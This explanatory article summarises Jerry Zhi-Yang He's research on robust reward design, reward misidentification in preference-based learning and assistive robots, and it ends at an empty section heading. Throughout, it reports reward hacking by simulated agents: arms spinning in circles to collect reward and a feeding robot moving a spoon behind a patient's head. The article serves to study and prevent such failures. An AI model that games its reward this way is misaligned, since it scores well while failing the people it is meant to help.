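# Jerry Zhi-Yang He on robust reward design and learning human objectives

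## Jerry Zhi-Yang He's research and the problem of specifying rewards

Jerry Zhi-Yang He is a computer scientist whose research at the University of California, Berkeley, concerns how robots and other AI systems can do what people want when nobody can say exactly what that is. Engineers often give such a system a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour, and leave it to find the behaviour that scores highest. If the rule omits something that matters, or gives it too little weight, the system can score well while doing something its designer never wanted. His papers, published between 2021 and 2025, study this problem in self-driving cars, robot arms that assist people with limited movement, and, most recently, language models.

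### Papers and collaborators

Anca Dragan, an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley, co-wrote all five papers. She runs the InterACT Lab, which develops algorithms for interaction between people and robots. According to CITRIS's profile *Anca Dragan*, one of the lab's core problems is AI alignment, which means getting robots, cars, language models or recommendation systems to do what people actually want. Dragan is also a co-principal investigator at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to UC Tech News's *AI agents that do what we want*. The center's *Our People* page lists Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, among its other faculty.

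The papers appeared at two conferences, the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR):

- CoRL 2021: He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, describe a method that finds situations in which a designer's reward function produces bad behaviour.
- CoRL 2022: He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, train assistive robots to adapt to unfamiliar people, with a method called PALM. Jerry He is the first of five authors.
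- ICLR 2023: Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, study why reward functions learned from people's choices go wrong. He is the second of five authors, after Jeremy Tien.
- CoRL 2023: He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, search for plausible human movements that make an assistive robot fail. Their method has the name RIGID, and he is the first of four authors.
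- ICLR 2025: He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, adjust how far a language model tailors its answers to the user. He and Sashrika Pandey are joint first authors, with two others.

Zackory Erickson of Carnegie Mellon University and Daniel Brown of the University of Utah co-wrote the three papers in the middle of the list, all of which use a simulated task in which a robot arm scratches an itch on a person's arm. The bibliography *Jerry Zhi-Yang He*, part of an index of computer science authors, has seven entries for the five papers because it lists earlier preprints of two of them separately.

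### What the machine maximises

An environment is one setting in which a machine must act. For a car, it could be a stretch of road with other vehicles and obstacles in particular places. At each moment the machine observes something about the environment and takes an action, such as steering or braking. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. Running a policy in an environment produces a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions from start to finish. The reward function assigns a number to each step of the trajectory, and the machine tries to maximize the total.

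There are two common ways to maximise that total. If software can predict the result of each action, the machine can plan by comparing possible trajectories and choosing the one with the highest total. In reinforcement learning, the machine starts with a poor policy, tries it many times, usually in simulation, and adjusts it towards whatever earned more reward. The car in He and Dragan's experiments uses planning, and the robot arms in the assistive papers use reinforcement learning. The reward function is the only information either method has about the designer's purpose, so a mistake in it directly affects the machine's behaviour.

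He and Dragan's driving reward is a weighted sum of six features: speed, control effort (how hard the car steers, accelerates or brakes), lane position, closeness to other vehicles, closeness to obstacles, and straying past the edge of the road. If φ is the list of features and w is the list of weights, the reward at each step is w·φ, and the designer's job is to choose w.

The weights are hard to set because they have to strike the right balance on every road the car will ever drive on. He and Dragan point out that firm rules, such as a ban on harsh braking, don't solve this because they are both too strict and too loose. Slamming on the brakes is uncomfortable and usually wrong, but it is justifiable at the sight of an accident. Rules against collisions and leaving the road would still allow tailgating, which most people would not want from a self-driving car.

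### A reward that passes its tests

An invented example, simpler than the one in the paper, shows how a wrong weight can go unnoticed. A car is behind a slower one and can either follow it or overtake. The designer wants the car to make progress without crowding other vehicles, and so writes:

score = progress − w × closeness

Progress is the distance covered in metres, and closeness is 100 divided by the smallest gap, in metres, to another car. The designer settles on w = 1. Suppose the weight that would produce the wanted behaviour on every road is w = 2.

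| Manoeuvre | Progress | Smallest gap | Score with w = 1 | Score with w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow, on any road | 60 m | 20 m | 55 | 50 |
| Overtake on road A | 100 m | 5 m | 80 | 60 |
| Overtake on road B | 100 m | 1 m | 0 | −100 |
| Overtake on road C | 100 m | 2.5 m | 60 | 20 |

Road A has plenty of room, and overtaking scores higher with either weight. On road B another car leaves a gap of only one metre, and following scores higher with either weight. A designer who tests the car on these two roads sees it do the right thing on both. On road C the gap is 2.5 metres. With w = 1 the car overtakes, because overtaking scores 60 and following scores 55. With w = 2 it would have kept following, because following would have scored 50 and overtaking 20.

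The reward function the designer wrote is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which would produce the behaviour people want in every situation. The proxy may match the true reward only in the situations the designer considered. Road C is an edge case, an environment where the current reward produces unwanted behaviour even though it worked in earlier test environments.

Regret measures how much the mismatch costs. It is the true reward lost by following the proxy:

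regret = (true reward of the best trajectory under the true reward) − (true reward of the best trajectory under the proxy)

On road C the regret is 50 − 20 = 30. On roads A and B it is zero, even though the designer's weight is half what it should be. Regret depends on what the machine does, so a wrong reward function causes regret only when it changes a decision.

The example also shows how little the first two tests established. The car passes on road A with any weight below about 2.67 and on road B with any weight above about 0.42, so every weight in between passes both tests. On road C, the car overtakes if the weight is below roughly 1.14 and follows if it is above. Testing the car on ten more roads like A would have told the designer almost nothing, but testing it on road C reveals the flaw. Assisted Reward Design, the method in the 2021 paper, deliberately searches for roads like C.

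The true reward is an idealisation. He and Dragan assume that some setting of the weights gives the desired behaviour in every environment, both during development and after release, and that nobody has access to that setting. This assumption could fail because the chosen features may leave out something that matters, or because two reasonable people may want different things from the same car. Calculating regret also requires knowing the true reward, so researchers can measure regret exactly only in simulations where they have fixed the true reward themselves. With real designers, they have to use substitutes, such as counting collisions or asking people to rate the driving.

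### Where the error comes in

The difference between roads A and B and road C is a small example of distribution shift, a change between the situations seen in training or testing and those met later. All four papers on cars and robots involve distribution shift, but its cause and the part of the system at fault vary. The errors they address have three sources: the designer writes the wrong reward, the machine learns the wrong reward from people's choices, or the machine encounters a person unlike those it trained with. In each case, the machine can do well on the check its builders would naturally run.

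Designers who write the wrong reward usually revise it. He and Dragan describe reward design as a loop in which the designer picks some environments, finds weights that work in them, comes across a new environment where the weights fail, adds it to the collection and starts again. There are far too many environments to test them all, since they might include every situation in a driving dataset of several million miles. The loop can therefore continue after release, when the next failure happens on a real road. He and Dragan acknowledge that if the world after release differs drastically from anything available during development, there will be failures that no choice among the development environments could have revealed.

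Another approach, preference-based reward learning, doesn't require people to set the weights. People are shown pairs of trajectories and choose the one they prefer in each, and an algorithm fits a reward function that agrees with their choices. People often find this easier than demonstrating a task or scoring behaviour numerically, and it takes no expertise. But the learned reward function can agree with their choices while rewarding something other than what they based those choices on.

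Suppose the left lane was nearly always the emptier one in the recorded drives. People preferred the drives that kept a safe distance, and these would also tend to be the drives further to the left. A reward function that scored only leftward position could then predict most of the choices, including those the researchers had set aside for checking, because the same coincidence holds in those recordings. A car that maximised this reward would keep going left, past the lane and off the road.

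Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that predicts held-out preferences well but produces poor behaviour when a machine optimises it. This can happen even on a familiar road, because seeking a high score takes the car into situations that were absent from the recordings, where the data never tied the learned reward to what people wanted. Optimisation itself causes this distribution shift, so high accuracy on held-out preferences is weaker evidence of a good reward than it looks.

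People are the third source of error, which can arise even when the reward function is exactly right. In the paper on PALM, He and colleagues model assistance as a task in which the person and the robot share one reward function, but the robot cannot observe all of it. For example, only the person knows where the itch is. The robot receives the reward as feedback while it trains with simulated people, but not when it helps a new user, so it has to infer from the person's movements what would help. The intended users have partial use of their arms, as some people do after a spinal cord injury or with multiple sclerosis, and the robot isn't told in advance how far a given person can move.

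The quality of the result then depends on whom the robot has trained with. The robot may misread an out-of-distribution person, someone who behaves differently from everyone in the training population. Designers can vary a simulated road by moving cars and obstacles, but varying simulated people is harder because each real person has their own preferences, strategies and physical abilities. He and colleagues write that they never expect to capture this diversity perfectly. The person also acts throughout the task, and He and colleagues observe in the RIGID paper that these independent actions change the situation the robot must respond to, and can make it unlike anything in training. The driving experiments leave this out because the other cars hold a constant speed, whereas a real driver might accelerate when overtaken.

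PALM helps a robot adjust to an unfamiliar person, while RIGID is used before the robot enters anyone's home, to find human behaviour that would make it fail. Context Steering, the fifth paper, also addresses individual differences, but in language models, and it does not learn a reward function or infer a hidden goal when it generates an answer. The user states something about themselves, and whoever runs the model sets a number for how strongly the answer should reflect it.

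## Finding environments that expose flaws in a hand-written reward

Assisted Reward Design is for designers who have written a flawed reward and don't yet know it. It extends an idea from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an earlier Berkeley paper that Dragan co-wrote. The paper argued that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants rather than as the definition of it.

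### A written reward as evidence

Their example is an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass, where it works, and never considers lava. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on her maps, so the reward she wrote is no evidence that she is indifferent to lava. A robot that takes into account which maps she used should be uncertain about lava but fairly confident about grass.

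Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a formula for how a designer picks a proxy reward:

P(proxy | true reward) = exp(β × S) / Z

S is the true reward the robot earns by following the proxy in the training environments, which are the ones the designer considered when she wrote it. β measures how well she chooses a proxy. With β = 0 she picks one at random, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to pick one that produces the best possible behaviour. Bayes' rule then inverts the formula, so a candidate for the true reward becomes more probable if it makes the proxy she wrote a likely choice.

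The normaliser, Z, is the sum of exp(β × S) over every proxy Alice could have written. It makes the probabilities add up to one. Without it, candidate rewards that give high scores to every trajectory would look probable whatever she wrote. Z is very hard to compute because each term requires planning the robot's behaviour under another proxy, and the number of possible proxies is usually infinite. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore estimate Z from a random sample of proxies. They also try a shortcut that sums over trajectories instead, which amounts to assuming that the robot has watched β demonstrations of the behaviour Alice's reward produces.

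In the invented overtaking example, every weight that passes on roads A and B remains plausible, but some of those weights favor overtaking on road C and others don't. A car with this belief has reason to doubt that it should overtake there.

In the 2017 experiments, the robot handled such doubts by choosing the route that did best under the worst of the plausible rewards. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. This cautious robot drove into lava less often than one that took the proxy literally, even when the designer had given it no feature that identified lava. But a robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key.

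In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues developed software that picks a few reward functions and asks the designer which is best. In their example, Alice is building a flight-booking agent and forgets to penalise overnight flights, because the best flight in her training set happens to leave by day. The software offers her one reward that would book a $6 overnight flight and another that would book an $8 daytime flight. Choosing the second reveals her preference against overnight flights. All the questions concern a single training environment, whereas He and Dragan vary the environment and let the robot choose which one the designer sees next.

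### How the method chooses an environment

The designer still writes and revises weights as in ordinary reward design, but software selects the environments, in a loop:

1. The designer writes a proxy reward for one or more starting environments.
2. The software updates its belief about the true reward. It represents the belief with 500 particles, each a complete set of weights. Using the formula above, it scores each particle by how probable the designer's proxy would be if that particle were the true reward. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the scores, so plausible weights multiply and implausible ones die out. This procedure is a particle filter.
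3. It draws 64 candidate environments at random from the development set, which contains about 274,000.
4. For each candidate, it calculates how much the designer's next answer would be expected to reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. This is the information gain.
5. It shows the designer the candidate with the highest information gain.
6. The designer revises the reward, and the software returns to step 2.

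The aim is low regret after release, but the software can't optimise that directly because it has neither the true reward nor the deployment environments. He and Dragan use information gain as a substitute, reasoning that a car that had identified the true reward exactly would have no regret in any environment. To make the calculation manageable, they assume in step 4 that the designer's next proxy will equal the true reward, and they report that this works well in practice.

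Planning takes most of the computing time. Each proposal requires a planned trajectory for every particle in every candidate environment, or 500 × 64 = 32,000 planning problems. He and Dragan's planner solves 2.57 problems a second when it works on them one at a time, so a proposal would take about three and a half hours. In batches of 500, it solves about 158 a second, and a proposal takes about four minutes on a rented cloud machine. Batching works here because the simulated cars follow simple equations, and He and Dragan note that it would not be feasible for planning problems in general.

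Step 6 has two versions. In joint design, the revised reward has to work in every environment the designer has seen so far. In independent design, it only has to work in the new one, and the software combines the separate rewards into one belief. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan introduced independent design in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018). They wanted to avoid a common problem, where changing a weight fixes the behaviour in one environment but breaks it in another.

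Ratner and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid-world task with 30 participants and a simulated robot-arm task with 60. On average, independent design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Its advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. The two approaches performed about the same with only two features, because the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, because the designer had to consider everything at once anyway. Participants had an easier job than real designers, because the researchers showed them the trajectory to aim for. The researchers left open how to choose a good subset from a very large set of environments, which He and Dragan's method addresses.

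### A worked example of information gain

The following example is invented. Suppose the software has narrowed the true reward down to two candidates, A and B, which are equally likely. Its uncertainty is then exactly 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Suppose also that the designer can only write A or B, and that β = 2. The software is considering three environments:

| Environment | Plans under A and B | Chance that the designer writes the true reward | Information gain |
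|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same plan | 50% | 0 bits |
| 2 | Different plans, each earning 1 under its own reward and 0 under the other | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | Different plans, each earning 1 under its own reward and 0.9 under the other | 55% | 0.007 bits |

In environment 1 the car drives the same way whichever reward the designer writes, so her choice carries no information. In environment 2 the formula gives a probability of e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88, that she writes the true reward. If she writes A, the software's belief moves from 50:50 to 88:12. This leaves 0.53 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, so the information gain is 0.47 bits. With a more reliable designer (β = 5), the gain would be 0.94 bits.

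In environment 3 the plans also differ, but choosing the wrong one lowers the reward so little that the designer might easily write either reward function. Information gain is therefore highest where the plausible reward functions lead to different plans and choosing the wrong plan substantially lowers the reward. In a 2020 workshop version of the paper, He and Dragan describe edge cases as places "where the currently probable rewards contradict".

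The method looks for environments where plausible rewards disagree strongly. It tends to find failures because the current reward has a good chance of being wrong in those environments, but it doesn't search for failures directly. If the designer's current proxy and the true reward are both A, environment 2 reveals no flaw and only raises the probability the software assigns to A.

### Tests with simulated designers and robotics experts

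In the test task, a car on a three-lane highway has to merge into the leftmost lane past two other vehicles and two traffic cones. Its reward has the six features described earlier. In the first experiment, He and Dragan fixed a true reward and simulated a designer who chose proxies according to the formula. They compared their method with two simpler ways of picking the next environment, at random or by a difficulty score that rises as other vehicles and cones get closer to the car.

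After each of nine rounds, they measured regret in 500 deployment environments. The main text describes six random starting environments, while the appendix mentions five random seeds. Their method had lower regret than either alternative, in both joint and independent design (p < 0.05). It also did better than maximising the designer's latest proxy.

The proposed environments often looked unremarkable. In one, the current reward made the car crash on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles. The difficulty score repeatedly selected similar, crowded scenes, which often caused no failure, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with them. This is good evidence that crowding is a poor guide to where a reward will fail. It is weaker evidence about real designers, because the simulated designer made the kind of mistakes the method assumes.

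The second experiment used 14 robotics experts, all from the authors' institution. This improved on the workshop version, in which He and Dragan answered the questions themselves without knowing which method had produced them. The experts had ten minutes to get used to the features and then designed rewards over four rounds, with three methods and three random seeds.

He and Dragan report "a total of 36 individual reward designs" (4 × 3 × 3) but don't say whether this is per expert or for the whole study. It is more likely per expert, because 36 designs would make only nine runs of four rounds, too few for each of the 14 experts to complete one. If each expert produced 36, the study collected 504.

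As a substitute for regret, He and Dragan counted how often the resulting cars broke seven rules:

- driving too fast
- driving too slowly
- accelerating or steering uncomfortably hard
- hitting a vehicle
- hitting an obstacle
- leaving the road
- entering the wrong lane while merging

Rewards designed with the method led to the fewest violations on average, although the text gives no significance test. The experts also watched the car drive under their current reward in each proposed environment and rated its behaviour. By these ratings, the method found stronger edge cases than the difficulty score did.

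He and Dragan say it is common in industry to search for environments that cause many rule violations, but they argue that this misses subtler failures. The collision rule, for instance, applies only when the distance to another vehicle falls below a fixed minimum, so a car that passes just outside that distance gets the same score as one that keeps well clear. He and Dragan show several highly rated edge cases in which the car broke none of the seven rules, and in three of them it narrowly avoided a collision. Such cases are useful because the designer has to decide how close is too close. The study's own measure has the same weakness, since a lower violation count can't show whether the final rewards also eliminated near-collisions.

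### How well the assumptions hold

The method can only propose environments from its development set, so that set has to cover what the car will meet after release. He and Dragan say that obtaining realistic sets is an open problem. Their experiment was only a weak test of coverage, because the deployment environments had the same numbers of vehicles and cones as the development ones, and the vehicles started in a narrower range of positions.

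Even with a complete development set, the method could miss a flaw that few environments reveal, because it considers only 64 environments at a time. If one environment in a thousand reveals the flaw, each round has about a 6% chance of including such an environment, and nine rounds together have about a 44% chance. He and Dragan suggest constructing environments by optimisation instead of sampling them, but leave this to future work.

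The method also relies on the designer being nearly optimal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) criticises Inverse Reward Design for assuming that the written reward produces near-optimal behaviour. Its alternative can start from a reward that produces very poor behaviour and learns a correction from people's choices between trajectories. For Assisted Reward Design, the assumption is weaker than it sounds, because it covers only the environments the designer has worked on, and the method is meant for rewards that fail elsewhere.

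The simulated experiment also suggests that the method can work even when the designer is fairly unreliable. He and Dragan generated the designer's choices with β no higher than 0.1, while the software assumed β = 1. The method therefore greatly overestimated her reliability, but it still outperformed the alternatives. However, her mistakes were random, and real designers may repeat the same mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this limit of their formula in 2017 and hoped to develop versions that allow for systematic bias.

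A missing feature is a more serious problem. If the reward has no term for something that matters, none of the 500 particles has one either. They may all lead to the same wrong plan, in which case the information gain is zero and the method has no basis for proposing that environment. He and Dragan let the designer add a feature partway through, and the software then recalculates its belief from all the earlier proxies, but this helps only once somebody has noticed the omission.

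Information about the reward may not be the right thing to seek. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study software that asks an expert for demonstrations and infers the reward from them. They point out that once it is clear which action is better, learning exactly how much better doesn't improve behaviour. In a 10 × 10 grid world with two starting positions, a method designed to gain information about regret reached zero regret within 50 questions and clearly beat one designed to gain information about the reward. In an 8 × 8 grid world where the agent could start anywhere, the two did about equally well.

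He and Dragan's method selects environments for the information they provide about the reward, so its questions may sometimes concern things that will rarely affect the car. The formula partly guards against this, since environments with little at stake provide little information, but it doesn't account for how often an environment will occur after release. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) provides some further support for focusing on regret. In its grid-world experiments, policies were less likely to pursue a proxy goal when training environments were chosen by regret rather than at random, although choosing by regret didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

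Assisted Reward Design looks only one step ahead to save computation. He and Dragan accept that planning several rounds together could work better, and they list the lack of a formal guarantee as a limitation. Bajgar and colleagues show that a method that looks one step ahead can have a guarantee. Their software also picks one question at a time, yet they prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations it needs to reach low regret with high probability. This was the first such guarantee for active learning from imperfect demonstrations. It applies only to problems with finitely many states and actions, and the limit is extremely loose. For 100 states, four actions and a 10% allowance for failure, their formula gives more than two billion demonstrations. It shows that the process will succeed eventually, which no one has proved for Assisted Reward Design, but it gives a designer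 little idea of when to stop.

Reward design still takes a lot of trial and error, even for experts, according to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026). Language models now do some of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward function, trains a policy with it, and revises the reward based on the results. Higher scores didn't reliably mean better behaviour. In simulated walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural.

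Most of these systems search for a better reward within a given task, so He and Dragan's search for revealing environments could complement them. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. One of the full searches in the comparison used 40 training runs, while He and Dragan's method has to predict behaviour 32,000 times to make a single proposal. They acknowledge that this is intractable if each prediction requires reinforcement learning, and suggest training fast planners to approximate the results.

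## Why rewards learned from preferences can fail despite high accuracy

Reward misidentification can occur even when preference-based reward learning has large amounts of data and error-free preferences. In what Tien and colleagues describe as the first systematic study of the problem, one robot trained on a reward learned this way spun in circles, and another moved a spoon of food behind a patient's head.

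### From choices to a reward function

The standard method assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two trajectories, then:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If B's total is 2 and A's is 1, the person chooses B about 73% of the time. If B's total is 5 higher than A's, that rises to over 99%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the totals, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them.

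Tien and colleagues use a small neural network as the reward function. Its inputs describe the situation and the robot's action at one moment, and its output is the reward for that moment. Training works as follows:

1. The network, which starts with random weights, scores every step of two trajectories, and the software adds up the scores for each.
2. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two totals into a predicted choice.
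3. The software compares the prediction with the actual choice and adjusts the network to make that choice more probable.
4. It goes through all the pairs up to 100 times, stopping early if predictions on a separate validation set haven't improved for ten passes.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy for a million steps, using the network's output as the reward.

Some of the network's inputs are causal features, which affect the true reward. Others are nuisance features, or distractors, which don't affect the true reward but may be correlated with features that do. For a robot arm reaching towards a target, the distance to the target is a causal feature and the speed of the joints is a nuisance feature. Both can help predict choices. Causal confusion occurs when the learned reward depends on nuisance features because of this correlation.

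### The spoon behind the head

A learned reward can also fail if the network uses a causal feature in the wrong way. In the feeding task, a simulated robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and the true reward depends partly on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The following simplified example uses invented numbers and scores each trajectory only by the spoon's final position, measured in centimetres in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it.

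| Where the spoon ends up | Position | Score by absolute distance | Score by signed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far in front of the face | 30 | −30 | −30 |
| Close to the face | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the head | −20 | −20 | +20 |

If every training trajectory ends in front of the mouth or at it, the two reward functions give identical scores and predict every choice equally well. More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them. Behind the head, however, the absolute version penalises the robot for overshooting, while the signed version rewards it for going further. Comparisons between the last two rows would reveal the difference, but the training data contains no such comparisons.

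A few trajectories in the real data did go past the mouth, but the learned reward still kept rising as the spoon moved into the head and out behind it. Tien and colleagues found this by calculating how much the reward changed when they changed each input slightly. A correct reward would have risen until the spoon reached the mouth and fallen as it moved further.

### High accuracy, poor behaviour

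To generate preferences, Tien and colleagues first trained an expert policy on each task's true reward. They then replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, which gave them 324 trajectories of widely varying quality. They paired each trajectory with every other, making 52,326 pairs, and used the true reward to decide which trajectory in each pair was preferred. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 separate trajectories.

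The three main tasks were feeding, itch scratching, and Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target with its tip. The network's inputs included all the information needed to determine the true reward. The results below are averages over three random seeds. The last two columns give the learned reward's scores for the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward's score for its own policy | Learned reward's score for the true-reward policy |
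|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

Even the 60% success rate in feeding overstates how well the policy performed. Its average true reward was −27, compared with 129 for the policy trained on the true reward.

The last two columns show that the poor behaviour came from the learned reward, not from reinforcement learning failing to maximise it. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the unsuccessful policy a higher score than the successful one. If reinforcement learning had failed to maximise the reward, the successful policy would have scored higher.

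The same check can also show that reinforcement learning, rather than the learned reward, is at fault. This happened in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task in the paper's appendix. Under the reward learned from the largest dataset, the good policy scored 816 and the policy trained on it scored only 191. The true reward was probably easy to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs.

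In Reacher, a small error in the learned reward had a large effect. Joint speed was very weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive weight. This hardly affected the network's predictions, because speeds in the data varied little compared with what the arm could reach. But by folding up and spinning, the arm moved so fast that the small weight produced more reward than touching the target. The network had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, but its training data included no arm spinning that fast.

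More data of the same kind had mixed effects. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 0% to 1.3% in itch scratching. In Reacher, more data raised test accuracy from 0.939 to 0.966, but the policy's true reward fell from −13 to −43.

### What makes misidentification more likely

Removing distractor inputs helped a great deal on Reacher, and performance fell almost steadily as Tien and colleagues put more of them back. It didn't help on the feeding task, because the main error there involved the position of the spoon, which is relevant to the task. Removing distractors also requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant.

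Leaving out relevant inputs was much worse. When the reward network could observe all the causal features in the feeding task, the resulting policy succeeded 97.3% of the time. When it couldn't observe the food, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food either, so that information was needed to learn what people wanted but not to perform the task. In the main test, the reward network also had every causal feature, but the policy succeeded only 60.3% of the time, so success in this task seems to vary considerably with the details of training.

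In the itch-scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network's inputs contained enough information to learn this rule, but training failed even with more data, a larger network, perfect preferences and no distractors. Performance improved greatly once Tien and colleagues added a "scratched" feature, which indicated whether a proper scratch had just happened. They suspect that the network learned simple patterns involving a few inputs, and so missed a rule in which each input matters only in combination with the others.

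Larger networks did not reliably solve the problem. Performance improved steadily with network size only on the feeding task with the largest dataset, and larger networks did worse when trained on the smallest datasets.

Tien and colleagues also simulated four kinds of imperfect judge:

- one who chooses at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and so sometimes picks the worse trajectory
- one who gives less weight to the earlier part of a trajectory
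- one who skips a pair when both trajectories are poor
- one who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time

Noise in the preferences made the policies considerably worse while test accuracy stayed high. With the first and third judges, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect preferences, although the first judge mislabelled just under 3% of the pairs. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

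These experiments used simulated robots and no human participants. This makes the main result more convincing in one respect, since the method failed even with perfectly consistent preferences. They are weaker evidence of how often such failures would happen in practice, because real people's mistakes may not resemble those of any of the four judges, and the coincidences in a dataset depend on the collection method.

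### Measuring the shift

Tien and colleagues used two measures to check whether optimisation had moved the robot away from the data on which the reward was accurate. The first, EPIC, measures how much two reward functions differ over a chosen set of situations, with a lower number meaning closer agreement.

| Learned reward | Distance from true reward, on reward-training data | Distance from true reward, on situations met in reinforcement learning |
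|---|---|---|
| Feeding, perfect preferences | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, noisy preferences | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

In both comparisons, the reward that was closer to the true reward on the training data was further from it where the robot ended up. When causal features were hidden, by contrast, the faulty reward was already much further from the true reward on the training data (0.684 against 0.165), so EPIC would have revealed the problem. But computing EPIC, like computing regret, requires the true reward.

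The second measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Tien and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier to distinguish situations and actions in the reward's training data from those the new policy produced. In feeding, hiding the food raised the divergence from 4.7 to 45.7, and noisy preferences raised it to 13.2. The divergence was 15.6 without the "scratched" feature and 8.6 with it. But in Reacher with the largest dataset, noisy preferences led to a slightly smaller shift than perfect ones. A large divergence is therefore a warning sign, but a small one doesn't show that the reward is right.

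### Attempts at a remedy

Penalising the robot for leaving the training data did not help when Tien and colleagues tried it. They subtracted a penalty based on their classifier from the learned reward, and the results got worse at every penalty strength they tested. They had trained the classifier beforehand and kept it fixed, so the policy could exploit its errors as well as those in the learned reward.

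A later version of the idea, presented in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), worked better. It kept updating the classifier as the policy changed, and penalised departures from the situations and actions typical of a reasonable existing policy. In simulated blood-sugar control with a flawed hand-written reward, the existing policy had a true reward of about −73,000. Optimising the flawed reward lowered this to −599,000 without the penalty, but raised it to −48,000 with the penalty.

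They also tested a language model with a reward learned from preferences, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The score fell from 16.4 to 9.2 after optimisation without a penalty, but rose to 16.9 with one. The penalty prevented the drop, but the gain over the starting model was small. The approach also needs a reasonable policy to stay close to. The data in the 2023 study deliberately ranged from expert to random behaviour, so staying close to it would have been a weaker safeguard.

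Another response is to collect preferences about whatever the robot has started doing. In each round of an appendix experiment, Tien and colleagues took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original ones, and continued training both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, test error was very low but the policies were still poor. This is surprising because the new comparisons should have included the bad behaviour. Tien and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it didn't look for the most informative comparisons, so it doesn't rule out that better-chosen ones would work.

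Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried choosing more carefully which preferences to ask for. They built six small grid-world tasks designed so that irrelevant features coincide with success. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. The water is calm when the agent stops at the goal, so a learned reward function can reward calm water instead of reaching the goal. Their method, IMPEC, picks the trajectory whose rank would reveal most about the reward and sorts it into a single ordered list, which gives many more preferences without further questions.

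IMPEC had the highest average return in five of the six tasks, though the evidence that it beat standard preference learning was mostly weak (p-values between 0.01 and 0.37). It failed in two of 25 runs, and the standard method failed in six. In a task with lava to avoid, the standard method needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC was with 300. Chen and colleagues kept noise in the preferences low and warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to it, since one wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong place in the ranking.

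Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained a simulated robot to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. A standard Bradley-Terry reward was 98% accurate on similar scenes but 54% accurate when they swapped the colours. Their method also uses a person's stated reason for a choice, such as "the cube is larger", and trains the reward so that the part of its representation matching that reason accounts for the choice.

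When the preferences came with reasons, accuracy on the swapped colours rose to 82%. Some of that improvement came from training on a second task in which the larger cube was blue, but the standard method reached only 60% with the same two tasks. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the choices came with reasons. The preferences and reasons were synthetic, and real explanations may be vaguer or wrong.

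### Spurious features in language-model rewards

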